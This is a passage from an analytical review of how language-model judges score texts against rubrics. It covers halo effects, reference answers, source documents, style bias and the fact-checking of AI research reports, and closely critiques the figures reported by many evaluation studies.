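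The human raters' scores were the same in both comparisons, yet their halo rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36. The number of raters in the calculation probably explains much of this. Suppose each rater scores four criteria, and each score is the sum of the essay's quality, that rater's general impression of the essay (variance 0.5) and an independent error (variance 1). A rater's scores then correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 beyond what the essay's quality explains. If we estimate quality by averaging the scores of only two raters, each rater's impression becomes part of the estimate, and the residuals correlate at only 0.11, compared with 0.31 for 13 raters.

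The first comparison therefore probably made the humans look better than they were, because it calculated their halo from two raters at a time but the judges' halo from a panel of 12 judges and a human reference. The second may have made the humans look worse, because it grouped two of them with 11 models, and the models tend to agree with one another. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli's reported variances imply a correlation of about 0.77 between two judges' total scores, while the judges correlated with the human reference at only 0.47 to 0.56. If the models largely determine the estimate of an essay's quality, a human who consistently disagrees with them about the essay will appear to show halo. A fairer test would estimate quality from a separate group of experts.

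### One call for each criterion

Sunkavalli also tried a simple remedy on 125 ENEM essays. Six inexpensive judges scored each criterion in a separate call, without access to their scores on the others. The median halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not part of the original plan, but it is better evidence than the comparison with humans because the same judges scored the same essays both ways.

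The remaining correlation is unsurprising because the judge still reads the whole essay in every call. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show how hard it is to tell whether separate calls produce separate judgments. They had three language models score 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, on ten aspects in separate queries, and compared the results with the combined scores of 12 consistent human raters. GPT-4.1's logicality scores correlated with the raters' logicality scores at 0.81. When the researchers asked it for a single overall score instead, that score correlated with the raters' logicality scores at 0.92.

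The overall score did so well because the raters' logicality and overall scores correlated at 0.98. The raters had given the overall score first, so a halo effect may account for some of this correlation. A judge can therefore match human scores on a criterion without assessing it.

Bannò and colleagues tested whether language models could find the aspects on which an essay was unusually weak relative to the rest of the essay. On a measure where guessing scores about 12 out of 100, GPT-4.1 averaged 34 and a single human rater 31. For unusual strengths, GPT-4.1 averaged 32 and the human rater 35. Two human raters together did better on average than any of the models. The models' separate scores contained some information about individual aspects, though not much.

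Scoring each criterion separately is not necessarily more accurate either. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive LLM judges apply the same rubrics one criterion at a time and all at once. The nine sets of texts included essays by English learners, chemistry answers and chatbot dialogues. The table shows how many percentage points the judges gained in accuracy, measured against human labels, when they applied all the criteria at once.

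| Judge | Learner essays | All nine sets | The eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.9 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +6.1 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Rao and Callison-Burch counted the two methods as equal to within five points in 16 of 27 comparisons, each of one judge on one set. Only four differences were statistically distinguishable from zero before correction for multiple tests. Two of these, on chatbot answers and answers to users' questions, favoured separate judging. The other two, on the learner essays, were the clearest and favoured reading the whole rubric. Judging the criteria separately therefore did not improve accuracy overall, and it cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

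Better judgment may explain little of the gain on learner essays. All three judges scored these essays well below the human labels, and the two that gained became less harsh when they read the whole rubric. On a five-level scale, Luna's scores went from an average of 1.28 levels too low to 1.05. Its accuracy rose for syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. Halo in the labels could also have contributed to the gain. If human raters let one impression affect all six criteria, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

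The two runs were also eight days apart, and the judges were not fully consistent. When the researchers repeated the same whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the texts, 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed.

Scoring each criterion of a mixed rubric in a separate call is meant to keep one score from influencing another. But a separate question about correctness helps little if nobody checks the facts, as with Wu and Aji's crowd workers. None of these tests compared separate calls with a single call on essays with planted factual errors.

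### Spelling and style

A halo score doesn't show which criterion influenced which. Researchers can find that out only by changing one feature while keeping the content the same, as Jansen and colleagues did with spelling. The results for language models are mixed. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), the average score from one LLM-based system hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong. The system's developers intended this so that students wouldn't have to concentrate on spelling.

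*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that informal language and non-native phrasing lowered two models' scores for essays but had little effect on their scores for mathematics and programming answers. The models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers, and those scores had almost no correlation with human ones, so the models may not have been checking the solutions. This casts doubt on the paper's explanation that the models could recognize a correct solution whatever its style. If that explanation is right, it would support the idea that style matters less when correctness is easy to check.

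Kucia and colleagues found that open-weight models often scored grammar and conventions lower than people did. But if a judge takes the same amount off every essay's grammar score, the average total falls and grammar's effective weight does not increase.

### What a Korean rubric rewarded

A rubric can also favour polished writing without any halo effect, through the way it allots points. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1). The rubric had 16 criteria and gave 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression.

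The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44. Each of the three readers gave every model's essays a higher average score than the students' essays.

| Criterion | Points available | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
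| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Eight other criteria | 40 | 26.05 | 34.52 | +8.47 |

Spelling and register carry 15 of the 100 points but account for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the gap. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, which the rubric awards whenever fewer than 1% of the words contain errors, and 70 of the 72 reached the maximum for register. Spelling therefore had an effective weight of zero among the models' essays and mattered a great deal only when readers compared them with the students' essays.

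The 44.7% figure slightly overstates the effect of these two criteria, because it is a share of the gap after subtracting the criteria on which students did better. The models gained 23.39 points on the criteria where they led, 35% of them from spelling and register. Without these two criteria, the models would still have led by about 10 points out of 85. The large share of points for expression doesn't explain their lead either. When Park and Han weighted content, organization and expression equally, the gap grew to about 23 points, mainly because the models did so well on organization.

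The students' lead in creativity and natural phrasing is much less certain, because the readers disagreed. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students. Another gave the students an average of 4.17 out of 5 and no model more than 0.83. The third rated the students and GPT-4o equally and the other models lower. The reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total score, but only 0.23 for natural phrasing, 0.41 for creative content and 0.36 for creative expression. The scales were also crude, since the only printed scores for creative content were 0 and 10.

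The readers' suspicions about who wrote an essay could have affected the scores too. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. While scoring the new batch, they were not shown who had written each essay but recorded a guess. A reader who recognized a model's style might have been less willing to call its essay creative.

The main limitation is the sample of only six student essays, two from each of three school levels. The gap also shrinks from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school. The study can show how this rubric produced these totals, but not how Korean students compare with language models in general.

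It also cannot show whether the models' essays were accurate. Graders using the rubric judge whether the evidence is appropriate, sufficient and developed in depth, but none of its printed descriptions requires the evidence to be true, so an invented statistic that suits the argument could earn full marks.

### Quotations as evidence

Some scoring methods require the judge to support its scores with evidence. One is RULERS, which Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, typically of 20 items. The program then locks the checklist, so that every essay faces exactly the same items. The judge marks each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. For a trait such as organization, with n items marked d₁ to dₙ, the program calculates

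μ = Σ dⱼ / 2n

and converts this share of the possible points into a score for the trait.

The judge must also quote sentences from the essay to support its marks, and the program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence cited. For criteria such as coherence, the judge must quote a passage from a paragraph, and for those such as tone, it must give a short diagnosis with examples. If no quotation could settle an item, the program can flag the essay for human review. Finally, the judge's scores are adjusted to the human scale using 200 essays with human scores.

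RULERS with GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.708 on ASAP 2.0, the collection from which Rangel and Davalos drew their essays. The same model reached 0.458 when it graded directly from the rubric, and 0.541 after the same kind of adjustment to the human scale. The checklist procedure therefore improved agreement more than the adjustment alone did. On a set of summaries, however, other methods did better than RULERS when Llama models did the grading.

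The quotations seem to have helped little. Without them, agreement on the ASAP 2.0 essays fell from 0.708 to 0.683, with a standard error of about 0.04 for the lower figure. Agreement also fell on the three other datasets, which suggests a real but small effect. Both ASAP 2.0 figures are close to the 0.688 that Rangel and Davalos got from word counts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples, but a checklist that gives credit when something is present may also reward longer essays. Hong and colleagues did not use word count as a baseline.

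Quotations can still prevent some mistakes. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters gave points for citations to an essay that had none, and they would have found nothing to quote. But the program only checks that the quoted words are in the essay. The judge still decides whether they support the mark.

A quotation also can't show that a claim is true. The program would accept a quotation of the pupil's wrong year for the choice of Ottawa, because the words are in the answer. RULERS thus gives better support for presence criteria, but its check is still text-only rather than grounded.

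## What changes when the judge is given evidence

A judge can use a reference answer, a source document or related research to check whether a claim is true, but can't do this with quotations from the text itself. If judges rely on style because they can't check the substance, giving them outside evidence should make style matter less.

### A reference answer in mathematics

An early test comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers and give one overall verdict. Their prompt listed six factors without weights: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is the clearest grounded criterion. A judge can assess relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail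 mostly by reading the answer, and helpfulness falls in between.

With this prompt, GPT-4 often got simple mathematics wrong. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two chatbots answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When it answered the question separately, it got $280.

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions, with GPT-4 judging each pair of answers in both orders. In the first, they told GPT-4 to solve the problem before comparing the answers. In the second, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate query, without seeing the answers, and they added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the original prompt, 6 with the first remedy and 3 with the second.

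The reference was GPT-4's own solution, so it gave the judge no outside information. It probably helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the answers it had to grade. When GPT-4 solved a problem with those answers in view, it often repeated their mistakes.

Both remedies also cut the list of six factors to "correctness and helpfulness". Some of the improvement from 14 failures to 6 may therefore come from removing four text-only criteria. The shorter list can't explain the further improvement from 6 to 3, because both prompts used it, but with 20 judgments that difference could be due to chance. Measuring the effect of the mixed list would require a prompt that included both the reference and all six factors.

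### Questions that the judge could not answer

A judge that writes its own reference answer may get it wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the GPT-4 reference answers for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They corrected these and added 160 business and finance questions, which finance professionals wrote and answered. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses, marking it incorrect if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses without a clear consensus.

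Five of the six models then judged the responses for correctness alone. The table shows their agreement with the human labels when they judged one response at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). "Could answer" means the judge had answered the same question correctly itself.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not: no reference | Could not: own reference | Could not: expert reference |
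|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges could not answer, their agreement with the human labels averaged 0.12 without a reference, 0.15 with their own answers as references, and 0.65 with expert references. With an expert reference, the small Qwen model agreed with the human labels more than GPT-4o did without one.

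Part of this gain may come from the labelling, because the people who labelled the responses also had the expert reference, and they and the judges could have agreed because they relied on the same text. Kappa also depends on how many responses in each group were correct, so comparing references within a group is safer than comparing the two groups. The judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can presumably answer more of these questions.

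The quality of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference for a different question, and 0.21 with a reference that contained a planted mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same danger when judges supply their own references, because a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will mark down correct ones.

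The experiment shows that a correctness score can mean little when the judge has no reference and can't answer the question itself. It doesn't show that a reference reduces the influence of style, because these judges had no style criterion to score.

### Source documents

A reference answer works best when a question has one right answer. For other texts, a judge may need the material the text is based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the same judges with and without that material. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot had three retrieved passages but answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

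Three judges graded claims that people had already checked against documents, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge scored 0.775 when it had the documents, while the best scored 0.587 without them. Paying for a better judge therefore helped less than showing it the documents, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Kumar and colleagues also varied four inputs separately. Providing the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. This suggests that a more detailed rubric can't replace evidence, because the two help in different ways.

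The evidence also has to be the right kind. Giving judges a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. For news summaries, adding even a correct reference summary to the original article made judges lose 82% of the precision they had gained from the article. A likely reason is that a good summary leaves out many true facts, so a judge may object to a true statement because the reference doesn't contain it.

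*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a more favourable result for tasks without a single right answer. Strong reference answers generally raised or maintained the accuracy of 11 open-weight judges, and the weaker judges gained most. The two results can both be right, since a reference answer may help a judge compare answers overall but mislead it when it looks for unsupported statements.

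### Research ideas in fifteen styles

Testing whether evidence makes style matter less requires varying both. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with SciStyleBench, a benchmark built from 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Each idea has 15 versions, nearly all rewritten by a language model. Some change only the style, for example by making the text wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others change the substance by removing supporting detail ("hollow"), adding logical weaknesses ("flawed") or adding information ("enriched"). The rest combine several changes, such as flawed reasoning in a confident tone.

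Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. This is a mixed rubric, since clarity can be judged from the text alone but novelty depends on what other researchers have published. In the first setting, the judges saw only the idea. In the second, they also saw titles and abstracts from a fixed collection of papers in the same field. In the third, they saw the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea.

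Ji and colleagues used three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average size of

|(J_style − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain)|

where J is the judge's score for each version of the same idea. The plain version cancels out, so this is simply the average gap between a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better.

The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher. Each pair compares an enriched version with a plain one, a plain version with a hollow one, or a plain version with a flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a plainly written idea with good substance scores higher than a weak idea written in persuasive language. Ties count as failures in both measures.

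The table averages the published results for four general-purpose judges: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns leave out Llama, which performed far worse than the others and strongly affects the averages.

| Literature shown | SBI | SRR | AWR | SBI without Llama | SRR without Llama | AWR without Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 54% | 58% | 0.53 | 71% | 77% |
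| Fixed collection | 0.64 | 53% | 55% | 0.39 | 61% | 70% |
| Retrieved for the idea | 0.32 | 44% | 53% | 0.38 | 55% | 63% |

Retrieval more than halved the average style effect, but almost three quarters of this reduction came from Llama. With retrieved papers, Llama became less sensitive to style, and its SBI fell from 1.35 to 0.17. But it did not become much better at recognizing substance, and still gave the better version a higher score in only 11% of pairs.

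For the other three judges, the fixed collection reduced the style effect about as much as the retrieved papers did. If the judges had been using the papers to check the ideas, papers chosen for each idea should have helped more. Retrieval also made these judges worse at recognizing substance. DeepSeek-V3.2's SBI fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but its SRR also fell from 76% to 40% and its AWR from 75% to 42%. The simplest explanation is that the extra text made the judges less responsive to differences of any kind. Qwen3.5-4B is a partial exception, because retrieval reduced its SBI from 0.78 to 0.66 but hardly changed its other two scores.

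The smaller differences are uncertain. The published standard errors for SRR and AWR equal p(1 − p)/100, where p is the score. This is the square of the standard error for 100 comparisons, so the real standard errors would be as high as 5 percentage points. DeepSeek's losses are still much too large to be chance, but Qwen3.5-27B's fall in SRR from 51% to 42% could be.

The SBI also includes differences that aren't bias. If a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap between two scores for the same text is 2 × 0.5/√π, or about 0.56. Ji and colleagues report almost the same figure, 0.566, across the four judges and three settings. Style had its largest effect on clarity (1.185), but a wordier version may actually be less clear. The effect on feasibility (0.702) is harder to justify. The rewriting may also have changed the substance in a few cases, since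 human reviewers found that 93.1% of a sample of 320 pairs preserved it.

Retrieval was also unlikely to improve the SRR. A judge can often see that an idea lacks detail or contains a logical weakness without reading other papers, and can rarely tell from titles and abstracts whether a method will work. Titles and abstracts are more useful for judging novelty, but the SRR does not test novelty. The search might even find the published paper the idea came from, which would make every version look unoriginal. A better test would add to the idea a claim that one of the retrieved papers contradicts, then vary the idea's style separately.

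Telling judges about style worked better than giving them papers. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify an idea's style and advise the judge how to avoid being swayed by it. Across the three settings, this raised the four judges' average SRR from 50% to 76% and their AWR from 55% to 90%, while the SBI fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The small model learned from 2,000 examples, and if those examples included the same types of rewriting, it may have learned to recognize the benchmark's own versions. Simply asking the judges to consider style's influence helped much less.

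### Rubrics written from the judge's own knowledge

Researchers can ask a judge to recall what it knows before it scores a text, instead of giving it evidence. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often agree only because they respond to the same surface cues, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone.

One example is a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company, written for a period after 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its formatting and growth figures. Neither mentioned that China had banned this business model in 2021.

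Their remedy, MERG, has the judge write down relevant knowledge about the task, list biases that might affect its judgment, write a rubric, and then score each criterion with evidence from the text. For a Gothic horror story, this replaced criteria such as "Style" and "Grammar" with ones such as "Restraint in Revelation".

After these steps, the judges agreed less. Their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by the model DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from surface cues.

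But the judges were also using different rubrics, which would reduce their agreement even if they had never relied on surface cues. In a separate comparison, judges that wrote separate rubrics had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.25 on the two sets of texts. When they shared five headings but wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. The 0.70 is slightly higher than the 0.67 for the ordinary rubric, so recalling knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce agreement.

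Song and colleagues also report that MERG increased agreement by 0.22 on education and 0.27 on academic writing, and reduced it by 0.06 on literature. They argue that this pattern rules out random noise, because experts share more standards in the first two fields. However, they place finance and politics between these extremes, which is hard to reconcile with the overall drop of 0.18 at the same setting.

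More importantly, the study has no human scores, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether MERG made the judges more accurate. Greater agreement among the judges wouldn't have shown this either, as *Agreement Without Alignment* illustrates. Judges don't always share the same blind spots, though. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges assessed answers to questions about culture. Their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other on answer quality, compared with 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

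### Having evidence and using it

A judge can have the relevant knowledge and still not act on it. In the tutoring example, MERG led the judges to recall the 2021 ban. Claude then lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini again gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning policy constraints into a competitive advantage.

Judges may also disregard a reference in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference alone. A judge that followed this instruction would accept an answer that matched the wrong reference and reject the true one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the wrong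 reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning helped. One version of Qwen-3-30B reached 85.2% with it, while another reached only 49.3% without it. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

Ignoring a false reference is sensible if the aim is to find the truth, so it matters more whether judges also ignore true references that contradict them. Another part of the study suggests that they mostly don't. On questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, Lee and colleagues found that the judge graded about as accurately with that reference as with its own answer in its place. This fits the large gains from expert references that Krumdick and colleagues found on questions the judges could not answer. Judges may accept these corrections more easily than random replacements because they were unsure of their own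 answers and because a random replacement can be obviously absurd.

Sometimes the judge lacks a convention rather than a fact. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that judges came closest to human labels when the rubric pointed to something visible in the text, and did worse when a rubric level depended on what the raters knew about a wider group, such as how well learners of English usually write. A source document would not help, but sample essays with their human scores might.

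How judges receive evidence also affects whether they use it. Kumar and colleagues found that hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced error detection by 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the error detection achieved with the full source. When they numbered the sentences in the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Unlike the quotations in RULERS, these citations point to evidence outside the text under review, so readers can use them to check whether the judge was right.

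## Research reports and the facts their rubrics leave out

Checking a claim is fairly easy when the judge already has the right document. It is much harder with reports by AI research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, because one report can cite web pages for more than a hundred statements. People who write rubrics for these reports have to decide how much checking is practical. If a factual criterion takes too much work to check, they may narrow it, move it into a separate score or leave it out.

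### Separate scores for quality and citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the factual check into a separate score. It has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English.

For the quality score, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It first writes criteria and weights to suit the task. If the weighted totals are T for the report and R for the reference, the final score is

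100 × T / (T + R)

so a report as good as the reference scores 50. The judge has no access to the sources, and scores all four dimensions by reading. For the citation check, a cheaper model lists the statements that cite a web page, a program retrieves each page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. The table shows the results for six of the 16 systems.

| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
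|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between report quality and citation accuracy is −0.29, so systems with higher quality scores had, if anything, less accurate citations. Leaving out the two systems with citation accuracy below 50% hardly changes the correlation. With so few systems, it could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect accurate citations from a system with a high quality score.

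Quality correlates much better, at 0.64, with the number of supported citations. This makes sense, because a fuller report covers more of the task and also makes more claims, both supported and unsupported. Gemini's figures imply about 137 cited statements per report, and about 25 of them failed the check. For Perplexity Deep Research, about 3 of 35 failed. Gemini's 25 lower its quality score only if the judge notices something wrong.

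Neither the citation check nor the quality ranking measures whether a report's statements are true. The citation check accepts a statement that matches a mistaken web page, and it ignores statements without a citation. *ReportBench* (2025) checks uncited statements by having several models vote on whether they are correct, but the models can make the same mistake. The quality ranking may also favour Gemini, because Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports and a Gemini model did the judging.

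Du and colleagues validated the quality score against experts, who rated reports on the same four dimensions and overall. The judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%). But the experts weren't asked to score accuracy separately, so this is evidence that the judge's ratings match their impression of quality, not that the judge or the experts detected false claims. Removing all the weights lowered the agreement only to 71.1%, as one would expect if reports that did well on one dimension usually did well on the others.

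Keeping the quality and citation scores separate prevents good prose from making up for bad citations. That advantage disappears when later work uses only the quality score. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models, which score answers during training, could pick the best of several reports. For tasks from DeepResearch Bench, the right answer was based on the quality score, without the citation check. People who had or were studying for a PhD then removed cases where their own judgment completely diverged from the score. A reward model that preferred the report with better citations could still be marked wrong.

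### Better presentation, worse citations

Revising a report can improve its presentation while damaging its evidence. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to reflect on their reports and revise them. Across three sets of questions, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gained 2.5 to 6.0 points for presentation and lost 5 to 7 for coverage. The share of its cited claims supported by their sources fell from about 75% to between 8% and 16%. A fall this large suggests that the revision broke the links between claims and sources, rather than making most of the claims false. A rubric limited to coverage and presentation would have shown only a small change.

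The other agents lost far less. In the first drafts of all the agents, including Sonar, presentation scores were between about 90% and 100%. Cited sources supported only 29% to 65% of all claims, counting uncited claims as unsupported. Presentation would therefore have had little effect on a ranking of these drafts, however many points it carried. It would still have raised every total, which matters if a report only has to reach a pass mark.

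### Checking only the key claims

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a benchmark from the Chinese AI company StepFun in which people compared pairs of reports on 70 general questions. They scored completeness, depth, readability and how well each report met the user's needs. StepFun says it didn't score accuracy separately because accuracy is hard to validate reliably in long, open-ended reports, and trying would take a lot of extra time and labour. Evaluators checked only the key conclusions and figures that mattered to the task. They counted what they found toward meeting the user's needs, along with whether the report showed an understanding of the request and used the right format.

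Leaving out a full fact check is defensible. Even the PhD students in *DeepFact* misjudged many claims in their own fields, and a check that unreliable may add more noise than information.

But other parts of StepFun's rubric reward the claims that evaluators don't check. Under depth, a specific figure, such as a market worth 50 billion, scores higher than a statement that the market is large. An agent that invents a figure that isn't central to the report can raise its depth score without losing points elsewhere. On serious topics such as news and history, a factual error means automatic rejection, but only if an evaluator finds it.

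StepFun used stricter rubrics for 40 questions on finance and law. Experts wrote them to deduct points for professional misconceptions and give a zero for fatal ones. The best of nine systems scored between 25 and 35. StepFun suggests that the scores depended more on a model's knowledge of the field than on its research tools. It did not report scores without the deductions, so we can't tell how much they changed the ranking.

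A rubric can also include an accuracy criterion that its judge cannot fully check. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has a rule called "Factual and citation accuracy", but its judge has no web access, so the rule covers only errors that the judge can recognize from the report itself or from common knowledge.

Other benchmarks make checking easier or do more of it. *DRBench* (2025) hides facts in the files of invented companies, so an evaluator knows in advance what a good report should find. It also checks claims against their citations and scores the writing separately. *DREAM* (2026) picks the 30 most important claims in a report and searches for evidence for and against each one.

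The number of checks makes a large difference. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and 8 are false. If a perfect checker examines k claims at random, its chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − C(32, k) / C(40, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance is 20% for one check, 50% for three and 69% for five. With 30 checks, it is nearly certain. Checking the most important claims is a better use of limited time, but false details elsewhere are then sure to escape.

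### One outside check per criterion

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, tried a compromise in which the judge scores each report separately on some criteria and compares two reports on the others. They collected 360 reports from nine research systems on 40 tasks. Language models drafted the 1,099 criteria, and people reviewed them.

When scoring a single report, the judge must settle one list of criteria from the report alone, such as whether it covers a topic. For a second list of criteria that depend on evidence, the judge must request one outside check of a representative claim. For the remaining criteria, it may request a check if the result could change the score. A second model reads the pages cited for the claim and does a limited search if necessary. The judge then reconsiders its score. The instructions state that a claim isn't false just because a source fails to open,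 and that one check doesn't certify the whole report.

A report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study for the operating temperatures of a machine called a spinning cone column. A check showed that the study was about a different process, and the evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task allowed only research from before May 2024. The judge had noticed that one source gave only the year, and a check showed that it came out in September. That score also fell from 4 to 3. In a third case, a check confirmed a technical explanation, and the score rose from 4 to 5.

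These corrections did not change how often the system agreed with a human reviewer who had compared 80 pairs of reports. The system reached the same result as the reviewer on 69 pairs (86%), with or without the findings from the checks. The judge matched the reviewer on 67 pairs when asked only which full report was better. Agreement was lowest on evidence, at 59%, compared with 79% on reasoning.

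The weights partly explain why the checks changed so little. Evidence carries 30% of the total, and each task has on average 2.65 evidence criteria for single reports. The average of these usually makes up half of the evidence score, and the comparisons between reports make up the other half. One point on the five-point scale is worth 25 points out of 100, so the mistake about the wine study would typically lower the total by

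0.30 × 0.5 × 25 / 2.65 ≈ 1.4 points

before any effect on the comparisons. The mistake about the date counted under a different heading, which averages about 17 criteria per task, so it would cost less than half a point.

The human preferences may also be a poor test of fact-checking. The reviewer received the question, definitions of the five dimensions and the two reports. The published procedure doesn't require the reviewer to open the sources. If the reviewer missed a false claim, a judge that caught it would get no credit and might appear less accurate.

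Wu and colleagues also tested whether the system could recognize deliberate changes to 40 reports. They compared it with a version that scored every criterion on one report at a time. The full system was right about the targeted dimension in 70 of 123 cases, and the simpler version in 50. Of the 20 extra cases, 15 concerned readability. On evidence, the full system was right in 8 of 18 cases and the simpler version in 9. The editors had kept the factual material, so the experiment did not test whether the checks catch false claims.

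The checks used only 16% of the tokens that Wu and colleagues recorded, or about 300,000 per report, not counting search fees. They also introduced mistakes. The judge sometimes lowered a score because a source was inaccessible, despite instructions not to.

### Criteria that need no search

Zhang and colleagues instruct rubric writers to include the facts in each criterion, such as the names of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics, so that grading needs no external search. The guidelines in *Rubricon* (2026) have similar examples. One criterion requires the report to state that the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of WEC Energy's stock was 16.33%. Another gives the full title of a study where an earlier draft had only "Anderson et al".

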